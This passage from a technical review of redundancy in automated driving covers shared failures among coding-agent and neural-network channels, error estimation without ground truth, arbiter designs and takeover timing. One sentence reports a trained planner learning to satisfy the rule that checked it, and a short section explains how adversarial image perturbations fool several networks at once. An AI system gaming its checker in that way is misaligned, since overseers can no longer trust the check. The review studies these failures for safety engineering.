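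Twenty-seven of the programs never failed, while the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. In a simulated majority vote over all 17,296 possible groups of three, a group failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program.

The worst program caused 56 per cent of the failures, and a vote overrules it unless another program fails on the same input. Most of the rest came from one shared mistake. In each of the three languages, two or more programs failed together on exactly 419 inputs, and no group of three failed on more than 419. These figures are consistent with 18 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. There are 5,406 groups of three that contain at least two of those 18, and if each of these groups fails 419 times, the average over all groups is 131, as Ron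 and colleagues observed. On this explanation, the shared mistake accounts for 157 of the 387 failures of an average single program and nearly all of the 131 failures of an average group. Voting removed only about a sixth of the shared failures and almost all of the others.

Many programs made the same mistake when testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. A smaller group of failures came from the specification, which left open which of two equivalent angles to compare with a threshold. Because of rounding, the two can give opposite answers in borderline cases.

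Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The gain is real, but it depends on including a very bad program whose failures few others share. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening failed on any input, so any one of them would have done better than the average vote. A developer would have needed the million tests and the reference program to know that in advance.

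### How much of the possible gain a vote achieves

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction and five attempts for each combination. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests.

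If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they would share F₁F₂/T failures on average by chance. For example, two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests would share 0.9. Across the pairs of programs tested, the observed overlap averaged 2.04 standard deviations above chance, which would be about 2.3 shared failures in this example. For edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the excess rose to 3.39 standard deviations.

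To measure how much shared failures reduce the benefit of voting, Nogueira and colleagues divided the actual gain by the gain that independent failures would have given. An average program solved a problem completely 88 per cent of the time, a vote of three 90 per cent and a vote of five 91 per cent. Votes of three and five therefore achieved 43 and 44 per cent of the gain expected from independent failures, respectively. When all the programs in a group came from one model, these shares fell to 27 and 24 per cent. The best combination of two models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 59 per cent with three programs and 69 per cent with five. But the most reliable pair of models, at 97 per cent, did not beat the best model alone, at 98 per cent.

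Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. One problem required working out from a grid's layout which values were connected. The 34 partly correct programs examined showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of them relied on overall figures such as the grid's size and ignored the layout. A designer who judged only by those patterns would have overestimated the programs' diversity.

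The study leaves out the largest recent models and any problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed. Its percentages therefore describe mostly small or older models on moderately hard problems.

### Detectors, digits and altered images

Detecting objects in camera images is much closer to what a car has to do. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared five detection networks on images from the CARLA driving simulator, 2,000 for each of five camera positions. They counted a network as wrong on an object if it missed the object or reported one that was not there. For each combination of networks, they calculated the share of objects that every network got wrong and the share that every network got right. No voting rule can recover an object that every network gets wrong, and no sensible rule loses one that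 every network gets right, so these shares set upper and lower limits on the reliability of any sensible vote.

The first network, YOLOv8n, was wrong on 19.4 per cent of objects. With a second network of a different design, both were wrong on 9.6 per cent, and with five networks, all five were wrong on 4.4 per cent. In another test, YOLOv8n processed images from several cameras spaced 30 centimetres apart. With two cameras, it was wrong on both images for 15.5 per cent of objects, and with five cameras, it was wrong on all five images for 9.7 per cent.

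The errors within each pair were also far from independent. For two different networks, the shares "both wrong" and "at least one wrong" add up to 37.1 per cent, which is the sum of the networks' separate error rates. If their errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on at most 3.4 per cent of objects. The observed share is nearly three times that. For two camera positions, it is at least four times the corresponding limit.

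Networks from the same family shared more errors. YOLOv8n and a second YOLO network were both wrong on 14.5 or 15.6 per cent of objects, depending on the second network, but YOLOv8n and FCOS, which is not a YOLO network, were both wrong on 7.8 per cent.

A voting rule may not realise this potential. The best single network scored 0.588 on the usual 0-to-1 scale for detectors. When the vote kept every object that at least half of the networks reported, four networks scored 0.609, but five scored only 0.559, worse than the best network alone. The fifth network widened the range of correct detections, but the vote discarded many of them.

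Doran and Reif's experiments on handwritten digits gave similar results. They paired a simple, fully connected network, which misread 160 of 10,000 images, with a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns and misread 42. Despite their very different designs, both networks gave the same wrong digit for 19 images, or 45 per cent of the convolutional network's errors. If their errors had been independent, they would have misread fewer than one image in common on average.

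An attacker can also make networks fail together on purpose with an adversarial input, which is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong output. One standard method changes every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the network's error. For example, a simplified network might multiply each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and add the results. Changing every value by 0.01 in the worst direction would move the total by 3.1, although no single change would be visible.

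The altered image has the same effect on a second network if its weights have the same signs as the first network's. If half the signs agree, as they would by chance, the changes cancel. If 60 per cent agree, the total still moves by 0.6. Real networks are more complicated, but the same reasoning explains why an image altered to fool one network often fools another that has learned similar patterns.

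Gao and colleagues attacked their traffic-sign networks with this method and with a stronger one that repeats it in small steps. They report that the three-network system stayed more accurate than single networks, especially with weighted soft voting. This is some evidence that diversity helps, but an attacker who knows all three networks can look for a change that fools any two of them, which is enough to win a majority.

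None of these experiments involved a closed control loop. The missile and contest programs produced one answer per input, and the detector, digit and traffic-sign experiments used separate images. In a moving car, a detector that misses a distant lorry may detect it a second later, so a shared error in one image need not become a shared failure of the channels. But two networks may both misclassify a closed lane as open in every image until the car has entered it. The overlap in errors per image therefore cannot be converted directly into an overlap per drive.

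### Which differences reduced shared errors

The table compares ways to make channels differ. Most rows describe code or single images. The rows use different measures, so they show what helps within an experiment, but results can't be compared exactly across rows.

| What differs | Evidence | Effect on shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation only | Repeated answers from one language model (Nogueira and colleagues) | Voting by three achieved 27% of the possible gain, against 44% when models differed |
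| Wording of the instructions | Same study | From 41% to 44% of the possible gain |
| Programming language | Same study | From 37% to 44% of the possible gain |
| Camera position | One detector, two positions 30 cm apart (Nagao and Machida) | Objects that the system could not get right fell from 19.4% to 15.5% |
| Network within one family | Pairs of YOLO detectors that include YOLOv8n (same study) | From 19.4% to between 14.5% and 15.6% |
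| Network design | YOLOv8n with RT-DETR or FCOS (same study) | From 19.4% to 9.6% or 7.8% |
| Training data | Two identical networks, each trained on half of the digits (Doran and Reif) | No gain over one network trained on all of them |
| Type of sensor | None of these experiments paired a camera with radar or lidar | Not measured |
| Task | None of them paired a driving channel with a checker | Not measured |

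Splitting the training data between two networks brought no overall gain because each network was less accurate. In one configuration the two networks read 99.42 and 99.56 per cent of the digits correctly, and adding their outputs gave 99.57 per cent. A single network trained on all the data reached 99.58 per cent. Two developers who each collected their own full data set might do better, but the digits experiment did not test that.

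The random-variation row covers repeated answers from one finished model. The closest equivalent for driving networks is one network trained several times from different random starting values. Keller and colleagues warn that such networks often behave alike, which is consistent with the row's result.

The strongest claims that learned channels fail on different inputs rest on differences in sensor type. A camera and a radar fail for different physical reasons, so θ for the two channels should be high in different scenes. This reasoning covers errors of measurement but not errors of interpretation. For example, the radar may detect every cone in a row that closes a lane, and its network may still fail to classify the lane as closed. If the same people label the training data for both channels by the same rules, a gap in those rules also affects both channels.

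Giving the two channels different tasks, such as planning and checking, could also make different scenes hard for each. But training can undo this difference, as Yu and colleagues found when their planner learned to satisfy the rule that checked it.

### Do better models err more alike?

Models may share more errors as they improve. Developers train large models on much of the same public text, images and code, and sometimes on the outputs of other developers' models. They also tune them against the same tests. Models from different companies might therefore develop the same strengths and make the same mistakes.

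Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite among their twelve models. The weaker models failed alike because they made the same simple errors, such as using a slow method that ran out of time on large inputs. In one problem, 254 programs had that fault. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none. The stronger models' remaining errors overlapped less with the failures of other models, although repeated answers from the same strong model remained closely correlated.

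The missile experiments suggest the opposite. The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students' (on 387 inputs per million, compared with 702), but groups of three agent programs failed about three times as often as groups of three student programs (131 compared with about 40). The comparison is rough, because the reference programs and random inputs were different and a single geometric mistake dominates the agents' result. Still, that mistake appeared in more than a third of the agents' programs, whereas no input caused more than 8 of the 27 students' programs to fail.

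Both findings can be true, because "more alike" can refer to how often two networks fail together or to how often one fails when the other does. Suppose 1 per cent of scenes each cause half of all networks to fail, and another 9 per cent each cause a tenth to fail. Each network fails in 140 scenes out of 10,000, two networks fail together in 34, and when one fails the other does too 24 per cent of the time. Now suppose better training removes every failure in the easier group. Each network then fails in 50 scenes and two fail together in 25, so the pair is safer. But when one fails, the other now fails half the time, so the second network is a weaker safeguard against the first one's mistakes even though both have improved.

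A company that expects its main model to become very good can expect a second model of the same kind to add less protection over time, because the main model's remaining failures will be on scenes where most models of that kind also fail. A channel that fails on different scenes will remain useful.

### What a designer may assume

A designer should not assume that two learned channels fail independently. None of the experiments that tested for independence found it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify the assumption at the failure rates life-critical systems require.

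The measured overlaps are also larger than some safety models allow. Drago and colleagues, for example, allow at most 20 per cent of the failures of complex parts to be shared. In the detection experiment, a second network of a different design repeated about half of the first one's errors, and in the digits experiment the figure was 45 per cent. These networks err far more often than would be acceptable in a driving channel. The overlap may be different at lower error rates, and the last calculation gives a reason it might be higher.

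If a second channel fails on half of the inputs where the first one fails, it only halves the risk, however rarely it fails on its own. The same is true of a learned checker that misreads half of the scenes the doer gets wrong, and the same reasoning applies to the Guardian and Fallback in Mobileye's scheme.

A designer can measure how often the second channel repeats the first one's failures by collecting scenes in which the first failed and running the second on them, without waiting for both to fail on the road. If the second handles 300 such scenes without a failure, and the scenes are independent, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that it repeats fewer than about 1 in 100 of the first one's failures, provided those failures are like the collected ones. A scene that neither channel flags as a problem may never enter the collection, because somebody first has to notice that the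 first channel was wrong.

A vote reliably overrules a channel whose mistakes the others don't share, as it did with the worst of the agents' programs. It may not beat the best single channel, so that has to be tested. The strongest language model did better alone than in any pair, and adding a fifth detector made the vote worse. If the budget allows only one extra channel, the detection results favour a different network design over a second camera beside the first, and the theory favours a channel for which different things make a scene hard.

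## What agreement and disagreement prove when no channel is known to be right

The experiments on shared errors all had reference answers. Knight and Leveson used a 28th program, and Doran and Reif had images that people had already labelled. A controller in operation has no reference answers and can only compare its channels' outputs with each other. That comparison supports only some conclusions about the channels' errors.

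### Two channels

Suppose two channels answer the same yes-or-no question many times, such as whether there is an obstacle in the lane. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates and e₁₂ the share of inputs on which both are wrong. The share on which they disagree is then

d = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, gives the equivalent formula for agreement. The rate e₁₂ at which both channels err together cannot be negative, so their two error rates add up to at least the disagreement rate d, and at least one channel errs on at least d/2 of the inputs. If two channels disagree on 1 decision in 1,000, at least one of them errs on at least 1 in 2,000. If the requirement is one error in a million, that channel's error rate is at least 500 times too high, but the disagreement count does not show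 which channel it is.

Agreement between two channels sets no upper limit on their error rates. Channels that never disagree may both be right every time, or both be wrong on 30 per cent of inputs. A low rate of disagreement sets no upper limit either. Channels that disagree on 4 per cent of inputs may have error rates of 0 and 4 per cent, or of 30 and 34 per cent if the second channel repeats all of the first's errors.

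If a question has more than two possible answers, two channels that disagree may both be wrong, but the lower limit of d/2 still holds. It does not hold if more than one answer is right, as when two plans pass an obstacle on opposite sides.

### Three channels without an answer key

With a third channel, engineers can calculate each channel's error rate from the agreement rates alone, if the channels err independently. Let a₁₂ be the share of inputs on which channels 1 and 2 agree. For independent errors e₁₂ = e₁e₂, so

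a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂, which rearranges to 2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

The other two pairs give the same kind of equation. Multiplying the equations for pairs 1–2 and 1–3 and dividing by the one for pair 2–3 leaves (1 − 2e₁)², so

e₁ = ½ [1 − √((2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1))].

The positive square root is the right one if every channel does better than guessing.

If three channels have error rates of 2, 5 and 10 per cent, channels 1 and 2 agree on 93.2 per cent of inputs, channels 1 and 3 on 88.4 per cent, and channels 2 and 3 on 86 per cent. The expression under the root is then 0.864 × 0.768 / 0.72 = 0.9216. Its root is 0.96, which gives an e₁ of exactly 2 per cent. The same calculation gives 5 per cent for e₂ and 10 per cent for e₃.

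*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) traces the history of this idea. Condorcet analysed the correctness of majority decisions by juries in the late eighteenth century. Almost two centuries later, Dawid and Skene estimated the reliability of a group of doctors using only the doctors' judgements of the same cases. Platanios and his co-authors applied the formula above to a system that sorts phrases into categories. One of its classifiers judged whether a phrase was a city from its spelling, such as an ending in "burgh", and another from the words around it, such as "mayor of". On two sets of real data, the team's methods estimated error rates to within a few percentage points of the true values.

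The formula also requires each channel to be equally likely to err whatever the right answer is. Suppose one scene in ten contains an obstacle, and each of three channels misses 20 per cent of obstacles and reports a false one in 1 per cent of empty scenes. Each channel is then wrong in 2.9 per cent of scenes. Even if the channels err independently within each kind of scene, the formula gives an error rate of only 2.6 per cent, because all three err more often when there is an obstacle.

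Corrada-Emmanuel calls the formula incorrect because the joint error rate does not factor in this way, though he accepts the equations for agreement. His own method counts how often each of the eight possible patterns of three yes-or-no answers occurs. Because the total is known, the eight counts give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are the share of inputs whose true answer is yes and each channel's accuracy on yes inputs and on no inputs. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proves that only two solutions fit, the true one and the one with yes and no exchanged. Knowing that most scenes contain no obstacle is usually enough to tell them apart.

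Dependent errors among three channels add six unknowns for the correlations between pairs, one for each pair and each true answer, and two for the correlations among all three. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) defines the pairwise correlations. There are then 15 unknowns but still only seven equations, so infinitely many solutions fit the same counts. Platanios and his co-authors choose the solution in which the errors are as independent as possible. This choice is optimistic for a safety engineer, who needs to find out how dependent the errors are.

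### When all three are wrong together

If the same three channels keep their error rates of 2, 5 and 10 per cent on 95 per cent of inputs but all fail together on the other 5 per cent, the first channel's true error rate rises to 6.9 per cent (5 per cent plus 2 per cent of the remaining 95). The three pairs then agree on 93.5, 89.0 and 86.7 per cent of inputs, slightly more often than they would without the shared failures.

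| Channel | True error rate | Rate estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 9.5% |

The shared failures make every channel look better than it did without them. Using these estimates to predict the error rate of a majority vote would give 0.7 per cent, but the true rate is 5.7 per cent.

The agreement rates would be the same if all three channels were always right on that 5 per cent of inputs. The first channel's error rate would then be 2 per cent of 95 per cent, or 1.9 per cent, which is almost exactly the estimate. No calculation on agreement rates can separate these two cases, so cross-checking cannot detect shared errors. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) shows that four times as much data halves the statistical error of such estimates, but more data does not narrow the gap between 1.9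 and 6.9 per cent.

Disagreement rates can reveal some kinds of dependence. Suppose channels 2 and 3 each disagree with channel 1 on 5 per cent of inputs and with each other on 10 per cent. The formula gives channel 1 an error rate of about −0.3 per cent, which is impossible, so the assumption of independence must be false. Corrada-Emmanuel uses such impossible results to discard groups of classifiers that are too strongly correlated. On three standard data sets, the remaining groups sometimes gave estimates accurate to 1 per cent, but he reports that even small correlations remain a challenge. The worked example above would pass his test, since its estimates of 1.9, 4.7 and 9.5 per cent are all plausible.

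Counting how often the other two channels outvote each one is the more obvious method, but it never produces an impossible figure and so provides no warning. It is also slightly wrong when the errors are independent. For the original three channels, it gives 2.2, 4.6 and 9.4 per cent.

Researchers have tried to estimate the reliability of car sensors without ground truth because labelling field tests by hand is slow. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* describes the aim as learning a car's perception reliability from fleet data. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, apply the idea to redundant sensors in field tests, which are closer to real driving conditions than other tests.

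Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist, was asked on a mailing list how to get reliable data from sensors that nobody has assessed as reliable. He answered "you can't" (*Request for references on measures to manage failures for homogeneous sensor redundancy*, 2019). Mathematically, he is right to the extent that independence has to be established by some other means before agreement can count as evidence of accuracy.

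Logical rules and labelled samples can both provide outside evidence. A second paper titled *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses logical rules, for example that an object cannot belong to two exclusive categories. If one network classifies an object as a pedestrian and another as a lorry, at least one is wrong. The other kind of evidence is a labelled sample of the inputs on which all channels agree. In the worked example, all three agree on about 85 per cent of inputs, and roughly 6 in 100 of those agreed answers are wrong. A person checking a few hundred of them would discover the problem, but engineers who examine only disagreements would miss it.

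### Insufficiencies and faults on the road

Redundant computers were meant to handle faults, but faults may be the smaller problem. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) classified over 2,500 disengagements that companies testing automated cars in California reported for 2021. A disengagement occurs when automated driving ends and the test driver takes over. Functional insufficiencies caused about 69 per cent of the disengagements and faults about 14 per cent.

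The researchers, from the chipmaker NXP and Eindhoven University of Technology, also watched 32 road-test videos from nine brands, just over ten hours in all. They compared the street with the car's own display of its surroundings and noted 71 situations in which the system was insufficient. They judged that 62 of these could have led to a collision or other hazard if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had behaved differently.

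These counts are imperfect because companies describe disengagements in different ways, and some of the videos came from the developers, who may have chosen favourable drives. Test drivers also intervene before it is clear whether the car would have recovered. The data are from 2021, and the driving software has changed a lot since. Even so, five to one is a wide margin, and a pair of identical computers addresses only the smaller category.

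### Comparing judgements instead of outputs

Channels have to differ to protect against insufficiencies, but majority voting works poorly when healthy channels often disagree, as in the comparison by Drago and colleagues. In *The Safety Shell*, which shares some authors with the disengagement study, each channel judges the others' plans instead.

Each channel has a world model, which contains the positions and predicted movements of everything around the car, and a planner that proposes a path. Ten times a second, the system tests every channel's plan against every channel's world model, so two channels require four tests and three require nine. Each test estimates the probability and severity of events such as a collision at each moment of the plan, and multiplies them to get a risk. A plan becomes unacceptable at the first moment when its risk under any world model exceeds a threshold.

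The system then calculates how long the car could go on following each plan before emergency braking would be too late to avoid the danger. An arbiter uses this margin to choose a channel by three rules:

1. If a channel that the designers prefer has a safe plan, use it, but wait about two seconds after any switch before switching again for this reason.
2. If the margin of the channel in control is running out and another channel has a safe plan, switch to that channel. The arbiter may turn to a preferred channel earlier than to a less preferred one.
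3. If the margin is almost gone and no channel has a safe plan, brake hard.

In one simulated test, a pedestrian was about to cross the road. Channel 1 placed the pedestrian well away from the kerb and planned to drive on. Channel 2 placed the pedestrian close to the road and predicted the crossing. In channel 2's world model, channel 1's plan led to a collision, with a margin of 1.6 seconds. The arbiter's threshold for switching to channel 2 was 1.5 seconds, so it left channel 1 in control for one more cycle in case the error corrected itself. A tenth of a second later, the margin reached 1.5 seconds and the arbiter switched to channel 2, which continued the journey.

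The researchers compared this arbiter with four other designs in simulation, at speeds from 8 to 25 m/s. The first was a single channel with no checks. The second was a doer with a checker that triggered an emergency stop. The third had two perception systems and let the planner use only space that both classified as free. The fourth used two extra perception systems and Mobileye's safe-distance formulas to restrict the main planner. The table shows the tests in which channels missed a road user completely or detected a pedestrian who was not there. "Completed" is the share of runs in which the car reached its destination in reasonable time.

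| Design | Only channel 1 misses the road user: collisions | Completed | Channels 1 and 2 both miss the road user: collisions | Completed | Channel 2 reports a false pedestrian in the lane: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | Not tested |
| Checker with emergency stop | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shared free space | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Two extra perception systems | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
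| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When one channel failed, every design with a second assessment avoided the collision, and the Safety Shell's advantage was that it kept the car moving. With the false pedestrian, the second and fourth designs braked at 8 m/s², about as hard as a car can, while the Safety Shell's peak braking averaged 0.2 m/s². The Safety Shell braked less because its channels can plan a path around an object, real or not, instead of only stopping for it.

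When two channels missed the same road user, the two-channel Safety Shell collided every time, as expected from the worked example. The three-channel version avoided every collision, but only because the researchers left its third channel healthy. The arbiter rejects a plan if any one channel rejects it, so the healthy channel blocked the dangerous plan that the other two had approved. In another test, channel 1 missed a pedestrian and channel 2 missed a car in the next lane. Each rejected the other's plan, so the two-channel version braked hard, let the other car pass and then overtook the pedestrian.

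In the simulations, all the channels had equally good world models apart from the failures the researchers introduced. The researchers set the risk threshold by their own judgement of what risk was unreasonable. They warn against generalising from ten scenarios to real traffic, and they know of no method for measuring how different two channels are or how much their unknown weaknesses overlap. In a crowded street, the channels may reject so many plans that the car cannot move.

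### Three real driving systems in the same scene

Fu and colleagues tested whether real driving software has complementary weaknesses by running three systems through the same 11 simulated scenes. Baidu's Apollo, which is for city driving, used lidar in this set-up, as did Autoware.Auto, an open-source parking system. Comma.ai's openpilot, a motorway assistant, used a camera. A script drove the car, so all three systems received the same traffic regardless of their outputs.

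The researchers counted 42 insufficiencies: 9 in Apollo, 9 in Autoware.Auto and 24 in openpilot. Apollo performed best overall, but it detected one cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto detected the same cyclist on reaching the crossroads. Apollo also overestimated the size of a vehicle ahead, which Autoware.Auto measured correctly, and wrongly predicted that an oncoming lorry would cross in front of the car.

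The comparison supports the idea that a weaker channel can be right where the strongest is wrong. It does not show that an arbiter would choose correctly, because the researchers used the simulator's record of the scene to determine which system was right. They propose a design, Daruma, but have not tested it. It would combine the nine tests that check a plan against the world with ordinary fault monitors to give each channel a safety score. In their example, a vote would fail because only one of three channels plans to stop for a child crossing the street.

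### When two channels disagree and neither is trusted

In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2018), Törngren, Zhang and colleagues ask what a car should do when two different channels disagree, and note that the safety reports of General Motors and Waymo at the time gave little detail on this. Without a reference, the designer has to choose a rule in advance, and each rule has a drawback.

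The car can follow the more cautious channel, as the shared free-space design does. It then reacts to every false obstacle.

Following the more cautious channel can be dangerous. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway, 30 metres apart. One of the front car's channels reports an obstacle that is not there, and the car brakes at 8 m/s². The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first 3.25 seconds after the first began to brake, while travelling 12 m/s (43 km/h) faster. If the front car had followed the less cautious channel, there would have been no collision. It may even be unclear which choice is cautious. *The Safety Shell* gives the example of a car at a railway crossing that stops for a doubtful obstacle beyond the tracks and may then be standing in front of a train.

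When one channel reports an obstacle and another does not, whether braking is the better choice depends on how often the obstacle is real. If hitting a real obstacle does 50 times as much harm as braking for a false one, braking does less harm on average whenever more than 1 in 51 of these disagreements involves a real obstacle. Engineers cannot get that proportion from the channels alone, because a missed obstacle and a false one produce the same disagreement. They have to estimate it from labelled recordings, and it may be quite different on a motorway and in a town centre.

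Another rule is to keep the incumbent, the channel already in control, unless the danger becomes urgent. This gives false detections time to disappear, as many do within a few cycles, and keeps the car from switching back and forth. But waiting leaves less room to brake. At 20 m/s, a car needs 25 metres to stop at 8 m/s² and 57 metres at a gentler 3.5 m/s². The car covers the extra 32 metres in 1.6 seconds, so the arbiter has to switch 1.6 seconds before the last safe moment for the new channel to brake gently. If it switches only 1 second before, the new channel has to brake at 4.5 m/s². The last safe moment is an estimate, because the road's grip may not be known.

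The Safety Shell can also use each channel's recent record to decide which to prefer. Each time a channel's margin falls below the safe level, the arbiter becomes slower to switch to that channel. The researchers turned this feature off for their short simulations. It can penalize the wrong channel. If channel 2 often detects objects that are not there, channel 1's plans run through those objects and its record worsens, while channel 2 plans around them and its record does not. Without a reference, the record measures how often the other channels rate a plan unsafe, and those ratings may be wrong.

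The last option is to degrade, for example by slowing down, leaving the motorway or asking a human to take over. Slowing down gives the channels more time to agree before the car must brake, and an object is usually easier to detect from closer up. If a disputed object is 60 metres ahead, the braking delay is 0.5 seconds and the deceleration is 6 m/s², then at 20 m/s the car has about 0.8 seconds before it must brake, and at 15 m/s it has 2.25 seconds. However, the journey takes longer, and a slow car on a fast road is a hazard to the traffic behind it. Handing over to a human can also be dangerous because, as Fu and colleagues point out, the driver may not have enough time to take control.

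Degrading helps only if the disagreement appears early enough. In some of the Safety Shell tests, channel 1 never detected the road user, and channel 2 detected it between 0.1 and 1.1 seconds before the expected impact. The two-channel Safety Shell collided less often than the checker with an emergency stop, because it could brake while steering around the road user instead of braking straight ahead.

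## Whether the standby can take over in time and reach a safe state

An arbiter may choose the right channel and still fail to prevent an accident. The new channel has to take control before the accident becomes unavoidable, and then bring the machine to a state where it can safely stay.

### A time budget for takeover

A takeover has five steps, and the machine keeps moving during all of them. The table gives plausible figures for a car at 20 m/s whose monitor checks the active channel ten times a second.

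| Step | What happens | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The next check finds the error | Up to 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Confirm | Three more checks give the same result | 0.3 s | 6 m |
| Decide | The arbiter selects another channel and checks its plan | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Switch | The actuators start to follow the new channel | 0.01 s | 0.2 m |
| Settle | The brakes build up pressure | 0.5 s | 10 m |

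The car covers about 20 metres before it brakes fully, then needs another 33 metres to stop at 6 m/s². A healthy channel that decided to brake by itself would go through only the last step before full braking, so the takeover adds about 10 metres, more than half of it during confirmation.

A sudden steering error leaves less time. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the faulty channel accelerates the car sideways at 3 m/s², the car moves 1.5t² metres in t seconds. The new channel, steering equally hard the other way, needs another t seconds and another 1.5t² metres to stop the sideways movement. The total, 3t², stays below 0.8 metres only if t is less than 0.52 seconds. The first four steps take 0.51 seconds, so the takeover barely succeeds if the steering responds at once, and one more confirming check would let the car leave its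 lane.

Designers can confirm small errors over several cycles and react to large ones immediately, though this causes more false alarms. They can also limit how sharply any channel may steer. Halving the maximum sideways acceleration to 1.5 m/s² raises the time limit for takeover from 0.52 to 0.73 seconds, but it makes the car less able to swerve.

### Five milliseconds for a dead computer

Takeover can be much faster when a computer simply fails. In *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance in Inherently Redundant Fail-Operational Systems*, Dörr, Sandmann and colleagues considered a car with an electric motor in each front wheel and a separate computer for each motor. They put a small proxy unit between each computer and its motor, and triplicated the proxy to survive a hardware fault. Every millisecond, the proxy sends the computer a random number, which the computer must alter in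 an agreed way. If the answer is late or wrong, the proxy stops passing on that computer's commands and signals the other wheel's computer to run a reduced version of the same control program.

The researchers cut the power to one computer 300 times for each configuration. In the configuration closest to a real car, the proxy detected the failure within 1.380 milliseconds, and the other computer was ready to control the motor within another 3.187 milliseconds. The whole takeover took less than 5 milliseconds, and in this example a fault could become dangerous after 50 to 100 milliseconds.

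The prototype's proxy switches to the standby at the first missed answer and tests the failed computer afterwards, because testing first might take longer than the motor can safely go uncontrolled. If the computer recovers after a reset, it can take control back, so a needless switch does little harm, unlike a needless emergency stop on a motorway.

The other reason is that the new computer needs very little information. The proxy stores the control program's internal state, which is eight 32-bit numbers, and passes the latest copy to the computer that takes over. Sixteen numbers would have needed 40 per cent more capacity than the prototype's data network had.

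The prototype covers only the complete failure of one computer. A computer that calculates one wrong command can still answer the next challenge correctly and stay in control. So can a computer that runs a neural network perfectly while the network misreads the road.

### The memory that a learned standby lacks

Many learned controllers store information about recent events. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, the network may keep information about that person in its internal state until the person reappears. A cold standby that starts from the current image lacks this information, so it may plan to drive close to the van.

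Copying the memory is feasible if the two neural networks are identical. If the memory holds 100,000 32-bit numbers, the prototype's communication network, which needs about 95 microseconds per number, would take 9.5 seconds to send them. A modern one-gigabit link would take about 3 milliseconds.

Corrupted memory is harder to deal with. If a hardware fault began four cycles before the monitor confirmed it, the last four saved copies may contain the error. The standby then has to load an older copy and process the images that have arrived since. At 60 milliseconds per image, four images take 0.24 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels nearly 5 metres. If the network's mistake came from misreading the images, it will repeat the mistake when it reprocesses them.

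A hot standby builds up its own memory, so it needs no copy, but drift can make that memory wrong too.

### The jolt at the switch

Even a healthy standby can jolt the machine if its first command differs much from the active controller's last one. Suppose a steady crosswind pushes a car to the left. The active controller has added up the resulting error and now holds the front wheels 0.2 degrees to the right. A standby whose total starts at zero will point them straight ahead. At 20 m/s, a typical car would then accelerate to the left at about 0.5 m/s² and move about 25 centimetres in the first second. It would keep drifting until the standby's total grew large enough to correct it.

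Engineers prevent this by matching the states of the two controllers, a method they call bumpless transfer. If the standby's command is K times the present error plus its running total, they set the total to

last command − K × present error.

Engineers can set the standby controller's running total so that its first command equals the previous controller's last one, and any change after that is gradual. This works only if they can find and set that total, and a neural network has no single number that they could adjust in this way.

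Matching can also do harm. If the active channel failed by steering hard left, a standby that starts from that channel's last command will begin by steering hard left. The system should instead match the last command that passed its checks.

Another remedy is to mix the two channels' commands, gradually shifting the proportions from one to the other. Jäger and colleagues, whose delivery robot switches abruptly between controllers, explain that mixing gives smoother commands but makes safety harder to prove. The two commands can cancel each other out, as they can when two safe paths round an obstacle are averaged.

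### Why repeated switching can destabilise a loop

A controller is stable if it brings the machine back to its target after a disturbance. Switching between two stable controllers can still make a machine unstable, because they correct errors differently. One may quickly bring a car back to the middle of the lane but leave it pointing at an angle, while the other quickly straightens it but lets it drift sideways. If the system switches at the wrong moments, each controller takes over with an error that the other has just increased.

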